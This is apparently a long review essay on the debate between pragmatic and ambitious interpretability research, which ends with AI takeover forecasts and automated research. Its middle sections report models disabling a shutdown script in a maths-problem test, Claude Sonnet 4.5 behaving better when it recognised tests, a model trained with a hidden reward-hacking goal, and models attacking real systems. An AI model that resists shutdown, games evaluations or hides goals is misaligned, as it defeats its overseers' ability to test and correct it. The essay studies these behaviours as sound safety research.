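Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, made a different objection after LeCun again defended deep learning as engineering science in 2023. Gilbert told VentureBeat that engineers historically built on natural science, so they understood the mechanisms they used. The same theory lets them design a dam for a stream or a large river, and he thought the size of a telescope didn't matter either. He said large language models "are bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

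The telescope is a poor example for Gilbert too. Its size mattered a great deal, because a wider lens produced a much worse blur, and most makers didn't know why. The Atlantic cable supports him better. Thomson's theory predicted how the delay would grow with a cable's length before anyone had laid one across the Atlantic. AI developers use rules called scaling laws to predict how much a model's average error will fall with more data and computing power. These are closer to Smeaton's measurements of steam engines than to Thomson's equation, because developers found them by trial and they don't explain why the error falls. They are also little help in predicting which new abilities or faults a larger model will have.

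VentureBeat also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who himself compared training to alchemy and said that developers build "a process which builds the thing". Nobody chooses the individual settings of a neural network the way a lens grinder chose the shape of the glass. Animal breeding before genetics may be a closer precedent, since breeders selected for the traits they wanted without knowing how the animal's body produced them.

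### Bau's glassmakers

At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, the organisers asked Bau for his opinion on Neel Nanda's call for pragmatic interpretability, and he answered with the story of Venetian glass. The published version is *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). In 1600, he writes, the craftsmen of Murano could make almost flawless glass and had learned to grind it into spectacles. He calls this "Pragmatic Glassmaking" and does not belittle it, since he would be nearly blind without glasses. Then Galileo impressed the Venetian senators by showing them distant ships through his improved spyglass, and later pointed it at the sky, where it had no such practical use.

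Bau divides his own lab's research into three aims. One is to detect deception by comparing a model's output with the knowledge its internal workings appear to contain. This is the most pragmatic aim, and he expects more work on it. Another is to enlarge human understanding, so that people don't become passive users of machines with more knowledge than they have. His example is a paper by Lisa Schut and colleagues on teaching people things an AI has learned that no human knew. He considers this aim the most important and thinks researchers neglect it. The third aim, a scientific one, is to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are by studying how a network produces them.

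In the talk, Bau mainly defends the scientific aim. He argues that AI has brought about a "Copernican moment". Philosophers from Aristotle to Descartes treated rational thought as the mark of a human being, partly because they had no other example to study. AI is now a second example, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation. He thinks they should do this even if the answers have no practical use.

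A reader called Davi liked the essay but objected to how it portrayed Galileo. Davi wrote that Galileo had been struggling with the great scientific questions of his time and turned to the sky because he hoped to learn something about them. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and said he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings". He edited a paragraph to explain that Galileo already found Copernicus's idea compelling, but the essay still says that Galileo "was just curious".

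Davi's version is closer to the evidence, although it makes Galileo sound more determined than he was. Galileo had done little about Copernicus's idea for years, and he found Jupiter's moons unexpectedly. But he already knew the argument that the moons were relevant to, and he later watched Venus to test a prediction.

Galileo soon realized that Jupiter's moons could also be used to find longitude. Observers everywhere see the moons disappear into Jupiter's shadow at the same moment, so a navigator with a table of these times could compare them with the local time. Each hour of difference corresponds to 15 degrees of longitude. Galileo offered the method to Spain. It was too difficult to use on a moving ship, but surveyors later used it on land to correct their maps.

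Another reader, Dan, suggested that people become curious when they see a chance of making clear progress. Questions about the planets became more interesting once a telescope could settle some of them. This brings Bau's position closer to Nanda's than the story of the glassmakers implies. Nanda's team wants a measurable task that shows whether a researcher is making progress, and the phases of Venus served much the same purpose for Galileo.

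The story also doesn't imply that the glassmakers should have changed what they did. They went on making spectacles while a mathematics professor with different skills studied the sky. A company's safety team and a university lab could divide the work similarly. This would answer Bau's worry that nobody will study the fundamental questions, but a funder would still have to decide how many people each group should have.

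### Newton, Darwin and theories of change

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team, advises researchers starting a focused project to have a theory of change, an account of how their work would lead to the result they want. In the comments, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, replied that this way of thinking may keep people from making important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had thought of their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years.

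Rohin Shah, who leads AI safety research at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" work, so someone who thinks such work can succeed should usually prefer it. Ngo then said he was objecting to people who take an engineering approach to AI safety instead of a scientific one. He wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense included much of what universities call science.

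Shah thought his real disagreement with Ngo was about whether incremental safety work reduces the danger from AI at all. Shah believed that such work reduces the danger substantially overall, although any particular group might make things worse. Ngo thought its effects were too uncertain to rely on and that research based on principles was more likely to help. The history of technology can't settle this question, because the answer depends on how AI risk works.

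Ngo and Shah could both be right about progress in general. Suppose that 999 small improvements are each worth 1 and a single discovery is worth 2,000. Almost every step is then incremental, but the discovery accounts for two thirds of the total value. Shah's remark is consistent with this possibility. Ngo's two examples don't show that progress actually follows this pattern, because both were chosen from famous successes.

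Ngo's argument also applies better to individual researchers than to funders. Darwin couldn't have explained in advance what evolution would be good for. But a funder can have a theory of change for a whole group of curious people. Bush offered one when he wrote that some fraction of many investigations would prove useful. Requiring a theory of change from each researcher may be a mistake even if the funder needs one for the programme.

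Another commenter asked whether curiosity had also made AI dangerous, since it drove much of the field's progress until commercial motives took over. The commenter was reluctant to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because they might do harm without noticing. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field set this aim aside when deep learning gave it scores to improve. He admitted that such an account is easy to fit afterwards. In LeCun's history, a similar willingness to proceed without an explanation is what made AI work.

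A practical aim does not guarantee safety either. *What just happened?* argues that safety researchers who justified their projects by their expected consequences helped speed up AI development. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model look things up online. Some of its developers thought this would make models more honest. The essay describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

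People disagree about how much difference such work made. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without it. The essay replies that, in OpenAI's own tests, people preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size trained only on example answers. The essay itself leaves open whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. But the episode is a good reason not to judge a project's likely effects by the researcher's motive.

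### Planets and neural networks

Bau's comparison with Copernicus assumes that AI is a second example of thinking, but he also wants to study whether it is one, and in what sense. A model can produce a correct proof or a sensible plan, but that does not settle what Aristotle meant by reason. Bau's claim that we can now test some ideas about thought by experiment is better supported.

The order of events was also different in astronomy. Copernicus published his system in 1543, 65 years before the telescope appeared. As LeCun explains in his conversation with Manyika, people could already predict the planets' movements quite well, but some planets seemed to stop and go backwards. This is easy to explain if the Earth is also a planet going round the Sun, because it sometimes overtakes them. LeCun concludes that science depends on choosing a good way to represent a problem, which is a different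 point from his earlier one about inventions coming before theories.

Galileo therefore had rival theories to test, and the phases of Venus could rule one of them out. Researchers who ask what belief is have no comparable pair of theories about neural networks, although narrower questions can be just as precise. Bau cites work on whether a model represents meaning separately from any particular language. If it does, an experimenter should be able to copy the right internal activity from the model's processing of a French text into its processing of an English one, and the same idea should appear in the English output. If it doesn't appear, that is evidence against the theory.

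Planets also stay the same while people study them, even if that takes decades. Anyone with a telescope can still see the four moons that Galileo saw. But AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a careful account of one model may not apply to the next. Some findings may last, especially if different networks learn similar ways of representing the world, but researchers have to check whether they hold for each new model.

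Unlike a planet, an AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. Nanda's team describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. A researcher who only observes such a model may learn little beyond how it acts in tests.

In other ways, neural networks are much easier to study than planets. Researchers can run the same model a thousand times, change one part of it and see the effect, whereas Galileo could only observe. This control helps them deal with some of the problem of testing. For example, they can change the internal activity that seems to represent "this is a test" and compare the model's behaviour. But they need to understand the model fairly well to know that they have changed the right thing.

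## What practical and ambitious interpretability have produced

Since December 2025, interpretability researchers have had two openly competing plans: the pragmatic one of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and the ambitious one that Gao defends. Both sides can cite results, although they share many tools and people.

### The DeepMind team's method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a method in which a researcher with a practical aim first names the real goal, or "North Star", such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. The goal usually concerns future models, so the researcher then chooses a proxy task that can be studied on today's models. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researcher that they were closer to the goal. For example, a lie detection benchmark is a poor proxy if a detector can do very well on it by only flagging when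 a model writes "I should lie now", because that detector could miss every careful lie.

A proxy task can also be a single prediction. If researchers think an internal signal makes a model refuse requests, they can predict that removing the signal will stop the refusals, and then remove it.

The researcher tries the simplest methods first. The team did this when it investigated why models sometimes resist shutdown. In the test, a model solves a series of maths problems and learns that it will shut down before it has finished them all. It can also find and disable the script that shuts it down, and some models did so even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team could have spent months on the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Instead it read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused because it could not both finish the problems and obey. The team added an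 instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini then complied every time. (Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so confusion may not explain every case.)

The method gives researchers a set period to follow their curiosity. They pick a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, explore whatever looks interesting, and then try to show that their findings help with a proxy task, which they can choose after exploring. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and advises against extending a fruitless exploration more than once.

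One objection is that a two-week limit favours quick results and could stop the most important projects, since basic science may be more likely to produce breakthroughs. The team says this might be true, and its members disagree about how much open exploration to do. They agree that some of the field should explore freely, but think curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because many researchers enjoy it most, so the typical researcher should move towards practical work. They also describe the two weeks as a point to check in and decide whether to continue, and accept that some subjects, such as new network designs, need longer.

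The reply rightly focuses on what the next researcher should do, but its answer depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and nobody has counted them. The team itself finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Short checks also work only if a good idea shows some promise early, and Kepler's telescope with two convex lenses did not.

### Sparse autoencoders

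The team changed its plan largely because of its experience with one tool. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Many of these numbers are the outputs of neurons, the small units that do part of the network's calculation. Researchers had hoped to find a neuron for each concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars seen from the front.

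The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons to represent them. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A network with 512 neurons has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 such pairs. This works only if few concepts are active at once. "Cat" and "chair" together activate all three neurons, but so do "cat" and "bread", so the two cases can't be distinguished.

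A sparse autoencoder is a second network that people train to undo this mixing. It takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds the original from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, V, b and c are the numbers that training adjusts. In a common version, training tries to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features).

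The first part penalises bad copies, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. If training goes well, each passage switches on only a few features, and a person can guess what a feature represents by reading the passages that switch it on.

Sparse autoencoders never copied a model's activations perfectly. In 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's copies, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bigger autoencoders did better, and much of the field worked on making more accurate copies with fewer features.

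Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on this and later decided it had chosen the wrong measure. A lower error is better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the features to be useful. Common summary scores were also too easy to do well on. Features from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, could get scores for ease of explanation similar to those of features from trained networks.

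### Comparing autoencoders with simpler methods

In 2025 several groups tested the features on tasks, usually comparing them with a linear probe, which needs less compute than most machine-learning tools. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough.

Nanda's team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the detector's training data. The team expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar requests than ordinary probes. But ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single feature could not fit its training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests.

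Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, ran a broader comparison on 113 sets of labelled text. They chose conditions in which readable features should help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. The features performed best on some sets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested whether features could also steer a model's output towards a chosen concept. They used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

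*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites at least one partial exception, a study in which features were better at detecting personal information but worse when the text was all in English.

These are the best-controlled results in the dispute, because each study tested different tools on the same task. They also make sense, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of what researchers want to find, and it can use everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The autoencoder's features should be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

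Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a situation like that in 2025. They trained a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from the programs that rate its answers during training, including by exploiting their supposed quirks. One such quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, whatever the dish. They asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among the tools they used, while the fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

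The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The three successful teams also had two advantages, not just one. Nanda's team points out that the data included a few obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. The team still concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that they did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

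### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda's team opens its case with an audit that Jack Lindsey's group carried out at Anthropic before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so these tests couldn't show whether it would behave as well when it didn't think it was being tested.

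Lindsey's group intervened with a steering vector. In the simplest version, researchers average the activations for text that looks like a test, do the same for text that looks like ordinary use, and subtract:

v = average(test-like) − average(ordinary).

They then run the model while subtracting a multiple of v from its activations, so that it behaves more as if nobody were testing it. With this change, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 per cent.

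The 8 per cent doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved with customers, because the tests were contrived and the steering only partly solved the problem. The vector might also have contained something besides awareness of tests. If the ordinary text included more bad behaviour, for example, subtracting v could have caused the misalignment instead of revealing it. Nanda's team considers this kind of explanation and doubts it. Even so, the audit gave Anthropic good reason to distrust a perfect score, which is valuable just before a release.

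Nobody needed a full account of the network to do this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than plain steering. Both facts support the practical approach. However, Lindsey's group did not work the way Nanda's team recommends. It typically starts with an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries everything, following its curiosity until it understands what is happening. Lindsey told Nanda's team that measurable tasks were useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way, and he was wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda's team thinks that this group has good reasons to relax the limits on exploration but that most researchers don't.

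The leading example of practical interpretability came from people who explored freely, but Anthropic's upcoming release of the model largely determined their question. Lindsey's position resembles Langmuir's at General Electric, where the puzzle came from a company's product and a curious researcher decided how to study it.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons to want more than this. One is that different explanations can predict the same behaviour. An honest model and a scheming one may give identical answers, and outside tests reveal only a little at a time. He compares such testing to looking for a software bug by printing a few values instead of using a debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything. Programmers who switch to a debugger often discover wrong assumptions they had not noticed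 making.

His other reason is that future AI may be very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they can judge whether it will still work after the next change, or at least notice a problem before it fails. The navy's switch from lemons to limes illustrates the danger of not knowing why a method works.

Gao also disputes the idea that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. His main evidence is a comparison of circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers worked out how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", depended on more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. The researchers did not explain the network's other main component.

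In 2025 Gao's group trained models with nearly all connections forced to zero, so that each neuron could interact with only a few others. In these models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. For example, one circuit closes quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. Early in the network, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention channel finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, and the model writes the matching mark. Gao says people can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

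The group tested a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values from all the training text. If the model could still do the task, the circuit was enough to explain that behavior. This test is stricter than the 2022 one, which used averages only from similar sentences.

Two weaknesses limit the comparison. First, the group built its models to be easy to read, and such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. Gao expects that the method can be extended to existing models, but that is a guess. Second, randomly chosen neurons in the new models are much harder to understand than those in the circuits.

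The strictest tests check whether an explanation accounts for everything that matters to a model's behaviour. In causal scrubbing, for instance, researchers swap activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and see whether the model's performance suffers. Gao says that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can devise, which he takes to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve. He thinks researchers avoid strict tests because the results look no more impressive than older ones, and he wants the field to reward rigour.

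Gao is right that a hard test is better than an easy one that everyone passes. But when every attempt scores zero, researchers can't tell whether one came closer than another. They must rely on weaker measures for now, and work on sparse autoencoders showed that such a measure can improve for a year while researchers learn little. Gao's tests are better than the old ones because they check what the model does, but researchers should be just as suspicious of them. His nearest concrete target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018.

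### Whether anyone could understand a whole network

One reader replied to Gao that full understanding is impossible because a capable model has absorbed more detail about the world than a human mind can hold. Even someone who answers one question at a time, and can look up the relevant parts of the network, still has to show that no other part changes the answer, which requires dealing with the whole network.

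The same reader once hoped that reasonable arguments could replace a proof, but became less optimistic because of how networks behave. When researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, so the component looks unimportant when it isn't. Some attention heads also make the model's eventual answer less likely. The reader still wanted ambitious work to continue because it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to future models.

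Some leading researchers have had similar doubts. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who did much to found the field, as saying that a large part of the world of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Another reader defended ambitious work by arguing that practical tools can only achieve so much. If developers use a signal to catch bad behaviour, they also put pressure on models to hide it. Understanding what causes the behaviour might let developers fix the cause, and might be harder for models to evade. But this reader judged ambitious research by what it could achieve with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

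Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research lab Transluce, proposed a third approach in December 2025. He thinks practical work focuses too little on how a network builds complicated ideas from simpler ones, and that ambitious work is indirect and perhaps impossible. He would train an AI assistant to interpret the network by giving it a task that it can do well only if it learns something about the network's insides. One such task is predicting what happens when an experimenter switches off certain neurons.

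His group's first version has two parts. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts what the model will do from that list alone. After training on a large amount of web text, the decoder learns to answer people's questions about the model. Because each answer is based only on the list, a person can inspect the concepts that were used to produce it.

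Relying on an assistant avoids the limit on what a person can remember, because the assistant stores the information. It also gives researchers a clear score, which they can raise with more data and computing power. But the fullest understanding would then be in the assistant, a second network that people would have to trust or check. They can check many of its answers by experiment, but they can hardly check whether it has left out anything important.

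Anthropic has developed a similar tool that turns activations into sentences. According to Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish post about the announcement, the sentences suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview suspected they were in a test more often than they let on. This use of a general tool for reading a model served much the same purpose as the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

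### The return to neurons in 2026

Both camps had mostly accepted that single neurons were too muddled to study. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that an explanation built from neurons could be just as sparse as one built from autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons by mistake, rejecting evidence he had helped to find.

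Cammarata returned to the neuron for cats and cars and, after wondering for a few seconds what the pictures had in common, decided that it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In 2020, he and Olah had published a circuit as an example of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and he knows of no other published example that fits that pattern.

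His alternative explanation is that neurons develop new functions as offshoots of earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model in which he and Olah had found many of the puzzling neurons, adding newer design features that help deep layers learn. He kept the same size and training data. He had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer, but judged 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. This is his most convincing evidence that poor design made some of the neurons hard to interpret.

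The evidence for language models is weaker. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata split each neuron's activity into a positive and a negative half. He estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these numbers depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what is meant by one job.

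Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a comparison on a single older model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of its 307,200 neurons, and he now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the two figures use different standards of success, which is a bigger problem. The 2023 project scored explanations by how well a program could use them to predict a neuron's activity, not by whether the neuron had one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, also warns against reading the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like comparison.

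In November Goodfire published a more careful study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using a newer Qwen model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its average error in predicting text rose by 2.9 per cent. By an early estimate of the scaling laws, doubling the computing power used in training reduces this error by about 3.4 per cent, so the rise would cancel most of the gain from a doubling.

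They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random ones 95 per cent of the time. Random passages are easy to reject, so near misses would have been a harder test. Using the description in place of the neuron at its strongest activations undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

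IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda as saying that Cammarata's essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that he found its idea of a single meaning too loose. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could take part in a plan for world domination when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and many more groups of three or more. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether these techniques work on the closed models of the leading companies.

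Anthropic researchers reached a similar view of neurons by a different route. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two subjects are connected by the neuron's output, which adds the word "John" in both cases. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, but that the neurons involved generally represent related ideas.

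The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped to explain why most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide a model's dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

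Cammarata's essay, which came from months of open-ended looking, supports the ambitious side's hope that people can read a whole network, though it doesn't show that they can yet. It also supports the practical team's advice to try the easy thing first, since the field built elaborate replacements for neurons partly because of an example nobody had rechecked. Of the two Anthropic pieces, Part 1 makes the ambitious goal more plausible, while Part 2 follows the practical method by comparing neurons with simpler, better-established tools. Probes and other trained classifiers remain hard to beat with labelled examples.

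### Comparing the two records

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to Nanda's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that for most of its history the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some new basic research. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can't rely as much on reading it. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems.

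Two major teams have now made this change, but they talk to each other and face similar pressures, so their decisions aren't independent evidence that practical research works better. Lindsey mainly describes new needs, and a team can reasonably put aside a long project for urgent work even if the project was going well.

Nobody assigned researchers to the two approaches at random, either. The company teams have access to the newest models and plenty of computing power, while many people doing open-ended work have neither, so the two groups' results would differ even if both approaches were equally good. We also don't know what Nanda's team would have found if it had spent another two years on its old plan.

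Practical and ambitious interpretability are hard to separate even in a single success. People who wanted a complete account of neural networks developed sparse autoencoders, and auditors then used them to look for a hidden goal. A study like Hindsight would credit the audit to practical research, while a study like TRACES would credit it to the earlier search for understanding.

A few years are enough to establish some narrower points. The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that a partial understanding can expose a misleading safety test. The comparisons with probes are good evidence against using sparse autoencoders for tasks where labelled examples exist. But the lack of a complete explanation of any large model is only weak evidence that one is impossible, because people have worked on modern language models for only a few years. An interpretable GPT-1 would be a fair milestone for Gao's side, and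 if years of serious work failed to produce one, that would count against the programme.

Researchers could compare tools more fairly by repeating the hidden-goal game with many more teams. They could give every team the same model and training data, then choose at random which teams may use probes, autoencoder features, neurons or only conversation. This would separate the effect of access to the internals from the effect of access to the data, which the original four-team game could not do. It would still favour tools that already work over research that needs another ten years.

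## Deadlines, automated research and who pays for AI research

In TRACES, research done without an application in mind peaked 20 to 30 years before the products that used it. Even the directed science in Hindsight took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design. Some AI researchers now expect machines to outdo the best human experts, or escape human control, in less time than that. If they are right, a funder who copies what worked in the past may pay for results that arrive too late.

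### The forecasts

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and no government can stop them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures, in which he admits that he has no quantitative model and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. He feels that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover roughly as likely as not.

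His view had changed quickly. In September he estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

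Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computer chips, with each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify high confidence.

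Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most extreme warnings, such as a government falling within six months, are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover.

These people are forecasting different events, which matters for research planning. A takeover would make most unfinished safety research useless. Full automation of research is less clearly a deadline. AI might redo ten years of human work in a week, in which case the human work would have been wasted. But a good theory of how neural networks work could become more valuable, because people would need some way to check the AI systems doing the research.

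### Which work each forecast favours

In the earlier example, the long shot is worth twice as much on average as a safe one-year project, so it loses its advantage once delay halves its chance of still being useful. As a rough rule, then, a long shot like this should finish by the date when the funder thinks there is an even chance that the deadline has passed. The table applies this rule to the forecasts, counting from December 2026.

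| Forecast | Event treated as the deadline | Time until an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | 2 years or less |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 4 years or less |
| Christiano in September | Catastrophic loss of control | About 13 years |
| Erdil | Full automation | About 14 years |

The figure for Christiano assumes that a 15 per cent risk over three years continues at the same yearly rate. His November warning implies a shorter time, but he didn't give a number that would fit in the table.

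A one-year project passes on all four forecasts, and a 20-year project fails on all of them, including Erdil's. The forecasts disagree about projects of roughly three to 13 years. Ambitious interpretability probably falls in that range, since one of its defenders asked people to judge it by what ten years of effort could achieve. A larger benefit would justify a longer wait, so the table doesn't rule the work out even for someone who agrees with Patel.

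Short deadlines don't always favour practical work either. Christiano's main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. This makes sense if the practical methods are unlikely to work, however quick they are. He also wants companies to slow down, which would give slower research more time to produce results.

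Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive later than 2027, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer. That is a sensible standard for a whole research programme, but a single project can rarely meet it.

### Whether AI will shorten the lags

Lags in AI research are already shorter than those in the historical studies. Christiano and colleagues published their method of training AI from human preferences in 2017, and it helped make ChatGPT possible five years later. Software doesn't have to be manufactured in a factory, and researchers post their papers online within days of finishing them. But modern deep learning is only about 15 years old, so nobody could have observed a 30-year lag in it yet.

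Automated research might shorten the lags further. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the relevant capabilities for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They use a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

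METR also sent researchers to work inside Anthropic. They concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

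Results from everyday work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. By METR's definition, these rates suggest a horizon of only two or three hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. The criticism is fair, but the success rates OpenAI reports still doubled or nearly tripled in seven months.

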